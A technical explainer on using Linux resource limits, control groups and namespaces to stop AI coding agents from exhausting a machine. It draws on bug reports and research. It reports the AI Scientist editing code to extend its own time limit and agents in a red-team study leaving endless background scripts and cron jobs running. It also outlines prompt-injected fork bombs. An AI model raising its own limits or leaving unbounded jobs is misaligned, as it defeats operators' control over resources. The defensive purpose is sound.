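# Operating-system resource limits for AI agent processes as a defence against denial of service

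## How an AI agent can use up a computer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. The most familiar kind, the coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a computer. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and only its text reaches that computer. The commands run locally and use the same memory, processor time and disk as everything else on the machine. One command can start hundreds of programs, and a badly written loop can leave the computer unable to do anything else.

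Programs could use up a computer long before AI agents existed. In 1969, a program that only copied itself reportedly tied up a Burroughs mainframe at the University of Washington. Operating systems have since acquired limits on how much of a computer's resources a program or person may use, but those limits date from a time when people typed the commands. An agent issues commands faster and in greater numbers, often with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

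### From a line of text to a process tree

When a model fixing a bug needs to run the project's tests, it can only produce text, so it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. Here the tool is the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the input is a command such as `pytest -n 8`, which with a common plug-in runs a project's Python tests in eight workers at once. The *harness*, an ordinary program on the machine, reads the request, runs the command and sends the output back to the model as text. The model then writes its next request. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop and reports that tests took up more of the measured coding agents' shell time than any other kind of command.

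To run anything, the harness needs the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which shares out the hardware among programs. A *process* is a running program with its own memory. It contains one or more *threads*, which share that memory but run the program's instructions independently. Linux counts each thread as a *task*, so a process with ten threads uses ten of the machine's task slots.

Starting a program on Linux usually takes two steps. The first is *fork*, which duplicates the process that calls it, according to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. The duplicate (the child) has its own ID number and a separate memory, which at first holds the same contents as the memory of the original (the parent). The second step is *exec*, which replaces the program inside an existing process with another one. The process and its ID stay the same, which is why Ubuntu's *execve* page calls it highly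 misleading to describe exec as starting a new process, as people often do. Only the fork increases the number of processes.

The child also gets copies of the parent's *file descriptors*, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files, sockets and pipes. By default, these stay open through an exec, so the harness can get test results back by opening a pipe before it forks and reading what the child writes into it.

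To run the one line above, the harness forks, and the child execs a shell. The shell forks, and its child execs pytest, which starts eight workers. That makes eleven processes, counting the harness. If each worker loads a numerical library that runs sixteen threads, the workers alone occupy 128 tasks. A process together with everything it started, directly or through its children, is a *process tree*. Some members outlive the parent that started them, and these orphaned processes make the tree harder to trace. A server that hosts agents holds many trees at once. In Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for companies that run agents built on its Claude models, each session has its own subprocess with its own tree, so fifty sessions mean fifty trees.

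Forking a process takes few resources on Linux because parent and child share the same physical memory until one of them writes to it. At the time of the fork, the kernel only has to copy some bookkeeping tables and create a new task entry. This is convenient for test runners, but it also lets a *fork bomb*, a program that keeps forking copies of itself, multiply out of control almost at once. If every copy makes one more copy per round, a machine with enough room would have over a million processes after twenty rounds.

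### What runs out, and what a user sees

Memory is the most complicated case. The kernel gives each process a range of *virtual* addresses and maps them onto physical memory in small blocks called pages. The Linux kernel's *Concepts overview* explains that a program's working memory normally gets a physical page only when the program writes to it. A process can therefore request a large amount of memory without getting an error, and cause trouble only later when it starts filling that memory.

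When free pages run low, the kernel *reclaims* some. It drops cached file data that it can read again from disk, and moves other pages to *swap* space, an area of disk set aside for them. At first it does this in the background, but once free memory falls below a second, lower threshold, a program that asks for memory has to wait until the kernel has freed enough. The machine then seems to the user to be freezing. The pointer stutters, the disk is constantly busy, and a window can take half a minute to redraw. No error has appeared yet, and this stage can last a long time on a machine with plenty of swap.

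If reclaim cannot free enough memory, the kernel calls the *out-of-memory (OOM) killer*, a routine that kills a process so that the others can keep running. It selects the process by a score, without determining which one caused the shortage. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, the score runs from 0 to 1000 and is roughly the share of the allowed memory that a process uses, so a process that uses half of it scores 500. An administrator can raise or lower the score, or exempt a process altogether.

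For example, on a machine with 64 GB of memory and no swap, a database that has run normally all week holds 16 GB, which gives it a score of about 250. An agent has started two hundred test workers that hold 0.2 GB each, so they use 40 GB in total but score only about 3 apiece. If memory runs out, the kernel kills the database, even though the workers together use more memory, unless somebody has adjusted the scores.

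The messages in the table use the standard wording from GNU's *Error Codes*, except for "Killed", which the shell prints.

| Resource | What happens when it runs out | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Programs stall, then the OOM killer ends one of them | "Killed", or "Cannot allocate memory" |
| Task slots | Programs cannot start further processes or threads | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
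| Processor time | Everything slows down | Nothing |
| Disk bandwidth | Reads and writes queue up, including those to and from swap | Nothing |
| Disk space | Writes fail | "No space left on device", or "Disk quota exceeded" if one user's allowance is full |
| Open files | A process cannot open another file, socket or pipe | "Too many open files", or "Too many open files in system" if the whole machine has reached its ceiling |

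"Temporarily unavailable" is the mildest message in the table, but it signals one of the worst conditions, a lack of free task slots. A person then cannot easily find the offending program, because the usual tools for finding it also need a process to run in. GNU describes such shortages as usually "fairly serious" and system-wide, and recommends that an interactive program report the error to its user. A harness instead reports it to the model as ordinary command output. Retrying the command is a natural response to that message, but possibly the least helpful one.

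Running short of processor time or disk bandwidth produces no error message. The model gets its result late or the harness times out, and neither event identifies the cause. A shortage of one resource can also cause a shortage of another. Heavy swapping uses up disk bandwidth, so a shortage of memory can look like a slow disk.

### Denial of service and its causes

*Denial of service* is the loss of a system's availability to the people entitled to use it. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and users can lose work in either case. For agents, this section distinguishes four causes because they need different remedies even when they exhaust the same resource.

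The harness may use up the computer's resources even when the model behaves sensibly. Like other long-running programs, it can leak memory, leave files open and fail to clean up child processes. Anthropic's guide lists among the known limitations that memory grows over long sessions and that sessions never time out on their own. It advises operators to cap session length or restart the subprocesses periodically.

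An agent can also use up a computer by running a badly chosen command, such as one that starts sixty-four workers on a machine with four processors, or by running a failing command over and over. Zheng and colleagues found runs of up to 56 consecutive shell calls with the same test command. Some of those repeats were probably sensible, because the count covers only shell calls and an agent may edit files with a separate tool between tests, much as a person debugging by hand reruns the same tests after each change. Still, each repeat launches another batch of processes, and the next repeat comes as soon as the model has written another line.

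The third cause is hostile material that the agent reads or runs. A web page or a project's README file may contain instructions aimed at the model (a *prompt injection*), such as a request to run a command that is actually a fork bomb. The model may refuse. An attacker can also put the fork bomb in a test file, where it runs when the user asks the agent to run the tests. This is harder to catch because the model may never have read the file.

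The last cause is a hostile user of a shared machine. Anthropic's guide covers containers that serve several customers at once. One customer may want to slow the others down or take more than a fair share. That customer can study the limits and use up a resource they don't cover. A buggy harness or a model that makes a mistake overuses resources by accident, so it tends to run into whichever limit comes first.

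An early and well-known case of the second kind involves the AI Scientist, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2024. It proposed machine-learning experiments, edited and ran the code for them, and wrote papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the system, reports two episodes. In one run, the system added code to the experiment file that relaunched the file, and the number of Python processes grew uncontrollably until people intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) at every update step, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

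Nobody had attacked the system, and both changes look like ordinary programming mistakes. A cap on the number of processes would have stopped the first but not the second, which needed a limit on disk space. The account shows that an agent can use up a computer's resources without anyone intending it. It is poor evidence of how often agents do this today, because it is short, gives no process count, and describes a system that ran with, in the paper's words, "minimal direct sandboxing".

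*The AI Scientist* reports a third habit, which is that when an experiment exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The researchers would have preferred it to make the experiment faster. A limit is unreliable if the agent can edit the code that sets it, so it matters where the limit is set. The researchers recommended running the system in containers, with restricted internet access and limits on storage.

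### Four places for a limit

The narrowest limits apply to a single process. For example, a process gets the error "Too many open files" when it reaches its limit on file descriptors. Per-process limits are weak because a process can fork, and each child gets its own allowance. A limit of 2 GB per process lets eight workers use 16 GB in total, and each additional worker adds 2 GB.

A limit can instead cover a user account. Linux can limit the number of processes and threads running under one user ID, and an agent cannot get around this by forking, because child processes count too. But a developer who runs an agent on a laptop usually runs it under their own account, together with the browser and the editor. All of these count towards the same limit, so when the agent reaches it, the editor cannot start new processes or threads either. Running the agent under a separate account avoids this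 but takes some setting up.

The third place is a group of processes that an administrator, or the harness, has set apart. Linux does this with *control groups*, which count and limit their members' combined use of a resource. The group can include the agent's process tree and leave out the browser, which is close to what most people want. The Linux man-pages list both the account limit and the control-group limit among the reasons a fork may fail, along with two limits for the whole machine. All four produce the same error, "Resource temporarily unavailable", so the message does not show the model whether its own group is full or the entire computer is.

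The widest boundary is a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own kernel and a fixed allotment of memory, processors and disk. Anthropic names Firecracker, software that runs small virtual machines, as one option for companies that host agents themselves. It suggests starting with 1 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk and one processor per agent, and warns that the memory figure is a minimum. Because the virtual machine has its own kernel, a fork bomb inside it fills that kernel's task table, not the host's. But if the harness runs in the same virtual machine as its commands, a runaway test suite can crash the harness too, and the user loses the session, though other virtual machines on the host are unaffected.

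## Which processes count as the agent's

To limit an agent's process tree, the system needs a record of which processes are in it. The Linux kernel keeps five records that could be used for this: parent and child links, process groups, sessions, process-ID namespaces and control groups. These records match as long as every program starts its children in the ordinary way and waits for them to finish, but they differ when a parent exits early, when a program detaches itself from the shell that ran it, or when an agent hands a job to a service outside the tree.

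### Five records of membership

Each process carries the ID of its parent, the process that forked it. Following these links down from the harness gives the current process tree, but a link lasts only as long as the parent. When a parent exits, its children become *orphans* and the kernel assigns them a new parent. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024), this is the nearest living ancestor that has marked itself as a *subreaper*, a process that adopts orphaned descendants. Without a subreaper, the orphans go to *init*, the first process on the system (ID 1), so an orphaned test worker then has the same parent as an ordinary system service.

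Process groups and sessions exist to support shell job control, such as stopping a whole command line with control-C, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. A *process group* usually holds the programs of one command line, and a *session* holds several groups, typically everything started from one terminal window. A child process inherits both memberships and keeps them if its parent dies. But any program can leave by forking and having the child call `setsid`, which puts the child in a new session and a new group. For example, a model might write `setsid npm start &` to keep a web server running after the tool call, which puts the server outside the original group and session.

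A *process-ID (PID) namespace* is a set of processes with its own numbering, and containers commonly use one. Its first process is number 1 and acts as the namespace's init, so it normally adopts orphaned processes there. The kernel fixes a process's namespace at creation. According to the Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can start children in a nested namespace but never in an outer one. Calling `setsid` does not change either restriction.

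Control groups work similarly, except that processes can move between them. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document, explains that every process belongs to exactly one control group and that a new process starts in the group of the process that forked it. Moving a process requires write access to the membership files of the new group and of the nearest common ancestor of the old and new groups. An ordinary user who controls only one branch of the hierarchy therefore cannot move a process out of it, but an agent with administrator rights can. Moving a process does not move its existing descendants, so if someone puts a running harness into a limited group, the tool servers it has already started stay outside the limit.

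| Record | A parent exits | A child starts its own session | The system's cron service runs a job for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child links | The kernel gives the child a new parent | The link holds | Outside |
| Process group | Membership holds | The child leaves | Outside |
| Session | Membership holds | The child leaves | Outside |
| PID namespace | Membership holds, but if the namespace's init exits, every member dies | Membership holds | Outside, unless cron runs in the namespace |
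| Control group | Membership holds | Membership holds | Outside, unless cron runs in the group |

The last column is the hardest to deal with. Cron is a service that runs commands at set times, and it normally starts when the machine boots. An agent that schedules a job only adds a line to a file. Cron later forks the job, so the job gets cron's parent link, namespace and control group. None of the five records connects it to the agent. The same happens when an agent asks a container service to start a container. Cron runs a user's jobs under that user's account, so if the agent has a separate account, a limit on that account still counts the cron job. A virtual machine's limits also cover the job if the cron service runs inside the virtual machine.

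macOS has neither PID namespaces nor control groups, which leaves the three weaker records. That matters for the cases below, since most of them come from Macs.

### Why killing the harness leaves processes behind

When a user closes a conversation, the harness may exit, or somebody may kill it with an ordinary kill command, which signals only one process. In either case, the kernel frees the harness's memory, closes its file descriptors and gives its direct children a new parent, but by default it doesn't signal those children. Processes further down keep the same parents.

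A child process may still detect the loss of the harness through a pipe. If it reads its requests from the harness this way, it reaches the end of its input once every copy of the pipe's write end has closed, and a well-written program then exits. But a surviving sibling that inherited a copy can keep the pipe open. A test run that never reads its input keeps running even if the pipe closes.

A user report on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, describes the result in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with built-in agents. The orphans were *tool servers*, programs that give a model tools such as database queries, here through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. For each server, Antigravity started a bash shell, which started the package runner npm, which started the server. When a conversation ended, Antigravity's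 process exited without signalling the other three. The shell then had parent ID 1, and npm and the server kept running beneath it. After about eleven days, the user counted 1,706 processes for a single database server.

The memory figures in that report are inconsistent. The user gives 65 MB per process and 14.4 GB in total, but 1,706 processes of that size would need about 111 GB. The count is also doubtful, because the search command matched the server's name anywhere in a command line and so probably included shell and npm processes. Without those, there would be about 570 servers. The drop in swap use from 38.8 GB to 11.0 GB when the user killed the orphans is a more reliable measurement.

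*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports a similar fault in OpenAI's Codex. Codex can hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second agent session, and each subagent started its own set of tool servers. When the subagent finished, the shutdown code ended its shell processes but left the tool servers running. In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes killing servers that seemed to be left over. The Codex session still running then reported an error, so some of those servers had apparently been in use. A program's name doesn't reliably show which session owns it. The user proposed a prompt telling the agents to remove orphaned servers after each run, but the model would have the same difficulty telling which servers were orphaned.

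Another forum report, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), concerns Anthropic's coding agent running in the terminal of the code editor Cursor. Each time the agent used a subagent, a full copy of Claude Code kept running afterwards, and the copies accumulated until memory ran out.

These are complaints from individual users, so they don't show how common the faults are. They do suggest that the faults come more from the harness than from the model. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, an Antigravity user reproduced one such fault with three models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, and did not see it when running commands by hand in a normal terminal.

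### Zombies, and a listing that multiplied

Orphans are different from *zombies*, though people often confuse the two in forum reports. An orphan has not exited, so it can still use memory and processor time. A zombie has exited, and the kernel keeps only its ID and exit status until the parent collects them. A zombie uses almost no memory but occupies a process slot.

Enough zombies can still make a machine unusable. A user of OpenAI's Mac application reports in *Bug Report* that thousands of uncollected processes used up the account's process allowance, after which neither the terminal nor the editor could start anything. In *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes*, another user of the same version counted 30 new zombies in 55 seconds, or nearly 2,000 an hour, with no agent job running. In a third report, *[BUG] Integrated terminal leaks Zombie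 CoreSimulator processes (assetsubscriptiond) during Flutter run cycles*, a user blames zombies in Antigravity for more than 45 GB of memory use, but something else must have held that memory. The user also found that disabling an add-on fixed the problem.

In one case, the harness seems to have caused the overload by trying to list its process tree. The blog post *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes a Mac running Claude Code that slowed to a halt as the screen filled with "resource temporarily unavailable" errors. The errors came from failed attempts to start `pgrep`, a program that finds processes. Claude Code was calling it with the option `-P`, which restricts the results to the children of one process. But the Mac had an old third-party version of `pgrep` that ignored the option and returned every process on the system.

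A harness that walks the process tree lists the children of one process, then the children of each of those, and so on. With a working `pgrep`, this takes about one call per process. If the faulty version returned 500 processes each time, the first call would lead to 500 more, and those to 250,000. The author inferred this multiplication from the symptoms and from a similar fault in another program, and did not observe it in Claude Code's source. The other evidence is consistent with it. Nearly all of the zombies had a single Claude Code process as their parent, killing that process brought the count back to about 542, and the author believes that removing the old `pgrep` fixed the fault.

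Before finding the cause, the author started Claude Code through a script that set a limit of 1,000 processes. During the next runaway, the rest of the machine stayed usable. The count covers every process in the account, although the post describes the limit as a cap on Claude's process tree. The account had about 542 processes in normal use, so the runaway could add roughly 460 before reaching the limit.

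### Ways of stopping a tree

The Antigravity user proposed the simplest remedy, signalling the process group. The harness starts each command in a new group and records the group's ID. To stop the command, it sends the whole group SIGTERM, which lets programs clean up and exit, and after a grace period SIGKILL, which no program can catch. This would have reached the shell, npm and the server. It misses any process that has called `setsid`, and it fails if the harness crashes, because nothing is left to send the signal.

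Linux can clean up after a crash with a *parent-death signal*, which a process sets for itself and the kernel sends when its parent dies. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)*, children created by fork do not inherit the setting, so on a Linux version of the Antigravity chain, the signal would kill the shell but leave npm and the server running. A child may also get no signal if its parent dies before the child has applied the setting. "Parent" here means the thread that created the process, so if a harness starts a command from a short-lived worker thread, the end of that thread can kill the command while the harness is still running.

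Timeouts stop commands that hang while the harness is working normally. How much they help depends on which processes the harness kills when time runs out. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user running Cursor's agent on Linux under Windows describes hanging tests. The agent sometimes killed one process by its process ID and started the tests again, and several test runs were still using a lot of processor time after Cursor had closed. These runs had no terminal, so they did not get the hang-up signal that closing a terminal window normally sends. The user asked for timeouts to end every process the shell had started, which is another remedy on this list.

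Ending a PID namespace is much more thorough. When the namespace's init dies, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in it, including orphans and programs in their own sessions. No process inside can prevent this. A later attempt to fork into the dead namespace fails with "Cannot allocate memory" even when plenty of memory is free, which could mislead someone reading the log. A harness outside the namespace can also start the init with SIGKILL as its parent-death signal. If the harness crashes, the kernel then kills the init and every other process in the namespace. Only the init, a direct child of the harness, needs this setting, so it doesn't matter that its descendants don't inherit it.

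For a control group, the equivalent is a file called `cgroup.kill`. Writing "1" to it sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups below it. Without this file, a program has to read the list of members and kill them one at a time, and a fork bomb can create new members faster than the program can kill them. Brauner (2021), in *[PATCH v3 1/5] cgroup*, which proposed the file, explains how the kernel avoids this race. The kernel first marks the group as being killed and then signals its members. If a fork completes in the meantime, the kernel checks for the mark and kills the new child before it can run any of its program. A lock keeps processes from moving to another group during the kill.

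Writing to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group regardless of its PID namespace, including helper processes outside the container's own namespace. It also kills the process that wrote to the file, if that process is a member. To survive, a harness has to run its commands in a separate group and stay outside it. Another process, such as a service manager, also needs to be able to write to the file in case the harness crashes first. SIGKILL gives processes no chance to clean up, so a database that the agent was testing may need repair afterwards. An operator who wants to inspect the processes before killing them can write to `cgroup.freeze`, which pauses them.

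Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, a proposed addition to the kernel's documentation, warns that the usual permission checks on signals do not apply to these files. Anyone who can write to `cgroup.kill` can kill every process in the group, including other users' processes. The harness should therefore not let an agent's commands inherit an open descriptor for the file.

None of these remedies helps if something outside the process tree restarts the agent. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code include a fix for a fault of this kind, in which a stop command had no lasting effect if it coincided with the automatic restart of a background agent.

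### Jobs that are meant to keep running

A process may outlive its window by design. In Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for managing several Claude Code sessions, a session keeps working after the user closes the screen. A harness that killed every process when the screen closed would break this feature. The harness needs a record of which jobs the user wants to keep and for how long, because the kernel does not store this information.

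*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that left jobs running though nobody had decided that the jobs should keep running. The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, a shell and a scheduler. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock with 20 GB of permanent storage. The agents could run any shell command, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them over email and the chat service Discord and tried to make them misbehave. The paper reports eleven cases chosen to show that a failure is possible, and does not estimate how often such failures occur.

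In the looping case, a researcher who did not own the agents tried four times to trap them in endless work. The idea came from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut one down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped, which was a sensible reading of the request.

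The second request was to write the time of each check into a file and watch whether that file went out of date, so every check changed the file being checked. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that resources would be wasted and the scripts would be hard to find and kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

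In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare the two, but it resolved the confusion after about six minutes. The fourth attempt produced a lasting loop. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time they used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or fewer than 7,000 a day, a small load for any computer. Flux had also set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

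The scripts and the scheduled job matter more here than the conversation because they keep using the machine after it ends. A background script loses its parent when the shell that launched it exits, but it stays in the same control group unless something moves it. Whether the scheduled job runs in OpenClaw's control group depends on which scheduler the agent used. OpenClaw has its own scheduler, also called cron, and commands that OpenClaw itself starts belong to its control group. The same command would run outside that group if the operating system's cron started it. In either case, a cap on memory or processes would not have ended these jobs, since two small scripts can run for months without coming near a reasonable limit. Ending them would have required an expiry date or someone who noticed them.

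Shapira and colleagues also report a denial-of-service case. A researcher who did not own the agents asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the agents' owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. The agents had not warned him that anything was filling up. Ten such attachments would take up about 100 MB, or 0.5% of one agent's 20 GB of storage, so the machine probably did not run out of disk space. The bottleneck was more likely at the agents' outside email provider, where limits on the agents' own processes would not have applied.

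## Limits on one process

A *resource limit*, or rlimit, is a number that the kernel stores with each process, such as the most processor time the process may use. Every child process starts with a copy of its parent's limits, so the kernel can enforce them without tracking which processes belong to the agent. The copying also causes the weakness mentioned in the first section, because for most resources the kernel never adds up usage across processes.

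### Soft and hard values

According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, each limit has a *soft* value, which the kernel enforces, and a *hard* value. An ordinary process may set the soft value anywhere from zero to the hard value. It may also lower the hard value, but raising it again requires `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`, one of the *capabilities* into which Linux divides administrator rights.

Only the hard value constrains an agent. If a harness sets only the soft value, that value is a default, which any command can undo. The AI Scientist edited the code that held its time limit, and it would have needed only one line of shell to raise a soft limit.

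A process changes its own limits with the `setrlimit` system call. The `prlimit` call can also change the limits of another process, normally one under the same account. A child process inherits its parent's limits, and exec preserves them, so a harness can fork, set the limits in the child, and then exec the shell. Those limits apply to the shell and everything it starts, while the harness keeps its own. Changing the harness's limits later does not affect commands already running, because each process has its own copy.

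The shell's built-in `ulimit` command does the same job. The Bash manual's entry on *ulimit* explains that it sets both the soft and hard limits unless the user adds `-S` or `-H`, so an ordinary user who omits them cannot raise the limit again. Linuxtopia's *Preventing excessive memory usage* recommends a separate shell for limited commands for this reason. Some harnesses keep one shell open between tool calls, so if a model runs `ulimit -t 60` to protect a single test run, every later command in that shell is also limited to 60 seconds of CPU time.

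The system call takes an address-space limit in bytes, but `ulimit -v` takes it in kilobytes, according to O'Reilly's *bash Quick Reference*. A limit of 1 GiB is therefore `ulimit -v 1048576`, and entering the number of bytes instead sets a limit of 1 TiB.

The `prlimit` command can start a program with limits or change the limits of a running one. *prlimit(1)* (Bueso, 2026) gives the example `prlimit --cpu=10 sort -u hugefile`, which allows a sort ten seconds of processor time. If an operator sets a soft limit below what a process already uses, the process keeps what it has but cannot get more. This helps less than it seems to for address space, because the process can still fill any memory it reserved earlier.

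### What each limit counts

These five limits matter most for an agent's commands. The same mechanism also limits open files.

| Limit and `ulimit` option | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Address space, `RLIMIT_AS` (`-v`) | All virtual memory of one process, whether or not the process has written to it | Requests for memory fail with "Cannot allocate memory". If the stack cannot grow, the signal SIGSEGV normally kills the process |
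| Processor time, `RLIMIT_CPU` (`-t`) | Seconds of processor time that one process uses, with all its threads | SIGXCPU at the soft value, which normally kills the process, and SIGKILL at the hard value |
| File size, `RLIMIT_FSIZE` (`-f`) | The size of each file that the process writes | SIGXFSZ, which normally kills the process. A program that catches the signal gets the error "File too large" |
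| Number of processes, `RLIMIT_NPROC` (`-u`) | All tasks of the user account | Fork fails with "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Core size, `RLIMIT_CORE` (`-c`) | The size of the memory dump that a crashing process leaves on disk | The kernel cuts the dump short, or writes none if the limit is zero |

Two other limits remain in the manual although Linux no longer enforces them. `RLIMIT_RSS` was meant to cap resident memory, the part of a process's memory that is in RAM. This is the memory most people want to limit, but the setting had an effect only in early 2.4 kernels, and only for one rarely used system call. `RLIMIT_LOCKS`, a cap on file locks, stopped working after version 2.4.24. The `prlimit` command still has options for both, and an operator who sets the resident-memory limit gets no error message even though the setting has no effect.

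Processor time differs from elapsed time. A process with eight busy threads can use 600 seconds of processor time in 75 seconds. A test waiting for a network reply uses almost none, so the limit will never end it, and the harness needs a timeout for that case.

A program can catch SIGXCPU and save its work. If it keeps running, Linux repeats the signal every second until the process reaches the hard limit, then kills it. By default, `ulimit -t` sets the soft and hard limits to the same value, which leaves the program no time to save its work between the warning and being killed.

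The processor-time counter also starts at zero in each child process, according to the Linux man-pages. A test runner with eight workers therefore has nine separate allowances, including its own. Repeating a command starts new processes with new allowances, so a limit on processor time would not have shortened the run of 56 consecutive test commands that Zheng and colleagues found.

The file-size limit applies to each file separately. A process with a 1 GiB limit can still write a thousand 1 GiB files, which is roughly how the AI Scientist's checkpoints filled nearly a terabyte. The limit also has no effect on output that a command pipes to the harness. If the harness saves that output to disk, the harness's own limit applies.

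### Address space as a measure of memory

Suppose a harness gives its shell an address-space limit of 1 GiB, and the agent's test command starts 100 processes. Each inherits the limit, so together they can use up to 100 GiB. On a machine with 64 GiB, they can exhaust the memory without any of them reaching its limit, and the OOM killer then selects a process to kill.

Lowering the per-process limit doesn't cap the agent's total memory use. To keep 100 processes within 32 GiB, the harness would have to limit each one to about 328 MiB, which is too little for many compilers and test suites. The agent could still exceed the total by starting 200 processes. The total is bounded only if something also caps the number of processes. Even then the bound is loose, because Linux counts threads towards that cap and the threads of a process share one address space.

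The limit also applies to the wrong quantity, because address space includes everything a process has reserved, whether or not it is used. Many language runtimes reserve far more than they use so that their memory can grow without moving. Ordinary programs do the same on a smaller scale. With the usual settings of the GNU C library on 64-bit Linux, a new thread reserves 8 MiB for its stack and typically another 64 MiB once it begins to allocate memory. If a worker's numerical library runs sixteen threads, the fifteen besides the main thread reserve 1,080 MiB in total. This exceeds the whole allowance of 1 GiB, although those threads may have written to only a few megabytes.

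Forking increases the difference between address space and physical memory use, because a child's copy of its parent's address space takes up almost no physical memory at first. If a process with 900 MiB of address space forks ten children, the eleven processes have nearly 10 GiB of address space between them, but may use little more physical memory than the original process did.

An operator has no good value for a virtual memory limit, because a low limit stops programs that use little physical memory and a high one lets a process use too much. In one Cursor user's process listing, a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) had about 1 TiB of virtual memory, with at most 27 GiB in physical memory. A limit high enough for that linter to run would not protect any ordinary computer.

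`RLIMIT_DATA` covers a program's heap and, since Linux 4.7, some other memory. It leaves out part of the memory a runtime reserves, but it still applies to each process separately. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, advises limiting the memory of the whole service instead.

One advantage of an address-space limit over the OOM killer is that the error goes to the process that requests too much. If a buggy compiled program keeps requesting memory, its own request fails, and the model can read the error message in the command's output. The database in the earlier example would keep running. This works when the operator knows roughly how much address space the program needs.

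### A process count that belongs to the account

Unlike the other four limits in the table, `RLIMIT_NPROC` applies to a count of every task under the same user ID. Each process has its own value for the limit, and when a process tries to fork, the kernel refuses if the count has reached that process's value.

For example, a developer's account already has 400 tasks, mostly in the browser and the editor. The harness gives the agent's shell a limit of 100, meant to let the agent run 100 processes. The kernel accepts the setting, but the shell cannot fork until the developer closes most of their programs. Because commands built into the shell, such as `cd`, still work, the model may treat the failure as a fault in the particular program it tried to run.

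A limit of 500 would let the agent start 100 more tasks, but only while the developer's other programs keep the same number of tasks. If the browser starts another 100, the agent can't start any, though the browser can continue to fork if its own limit is higher. This probably explains why the Mac in the previous section stayed usable during the second runaway, since the user's other programs would have kept their usual limits.

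Under a separate account, the count starts near zero, and a limit of 100 allows 100 tasks. Threads still count as tasks, so the eight workers with sixteen threads each from the first section would exceed the limit. If several agents share the account, the limit applies to their combined total.

OpenVPN, a program for encrypted network connections, had this problem for years. Its service files for systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux computers, set the process limit to 10. According to an early bug report, the limit covered all the user's processes on the system, which was surely not what its author had intended. Lichtenheld (2026), in *[Openvpn-devel,v2] systemd* proposed replacing it with a limit of 20 tasks for each service. Services running under the same user had been competing for the 10 processes, and the nested shell scripts that configured DNS could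 exhaust the old limit on their own. An agent's commands often start nested scripts too, so they would soon reach a limit of 10.

### Privileged processes and user namespaces

The kernel does not enforce the process limit (`RLIMIT_NPROC`) on a process that has real user ID 0 (*root*, the administrator) or the capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`. Many containers run their programs as root. Unless the container translates user IDs, its root is the machine's root, and an agent running as root inside it can create more processes than the limit allows.

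The exemption also complicates starting an agent under a separate account. A launcher running as root forks, switches the child to the agent's account, and execs the shell. The fork succeeds because root is exempt. Before Linux 3.1, the switch failed if the new account was over its limit. Some programs didn't check whether the switch had worked and carried on as root, which created security holes. According to the Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)* (2017), the switch now succeeds, and the exec fails if the account is still over the limit. The error is again "Resource temporarily unavailable".

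A *user namespace* is a group of processes with its own translation of user IDs, so that root inside it can be an ordinary user outside. Linux used to count each user's processes across the whole machine, regardless of namespace. In *Count rlimits in each user namespace*, Gladkov (2021) gives the example of a service that runs a program as user 1000 in two containers, each with a limit of one process. The program never forks. The first copy starts, but the second fails because user 1000 already has a process in the other container. Giving each container a different user avoids this but complicates file ownership when files move between containers.

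Gladkov's change gave each user a separate task count in each namespace. A task also counts towards the user who created the namespace, and so on up to the machine's original namespace. If any of these counts is over its limit, the fork fails. The limit the creator had when making the namespace caps the creator's count one level up.

This lets the developer with 400 tasks limit the agent without a second account, provided that the harness creates the namespace before it sets the limit. Suppose the account's limit is 1,000 and the harness sets a limit of 100 inside the new namespace. The agent's count starts near zero, so the agent can have 100 tasks. Those tasks also add to the 400 outside, where the ceiling is still 1,000. If the harness instead sets the limit before it creates the namespace, 100 becomes the ceiling for the outer count too. That count is already 400, so the agent cannot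 fork.

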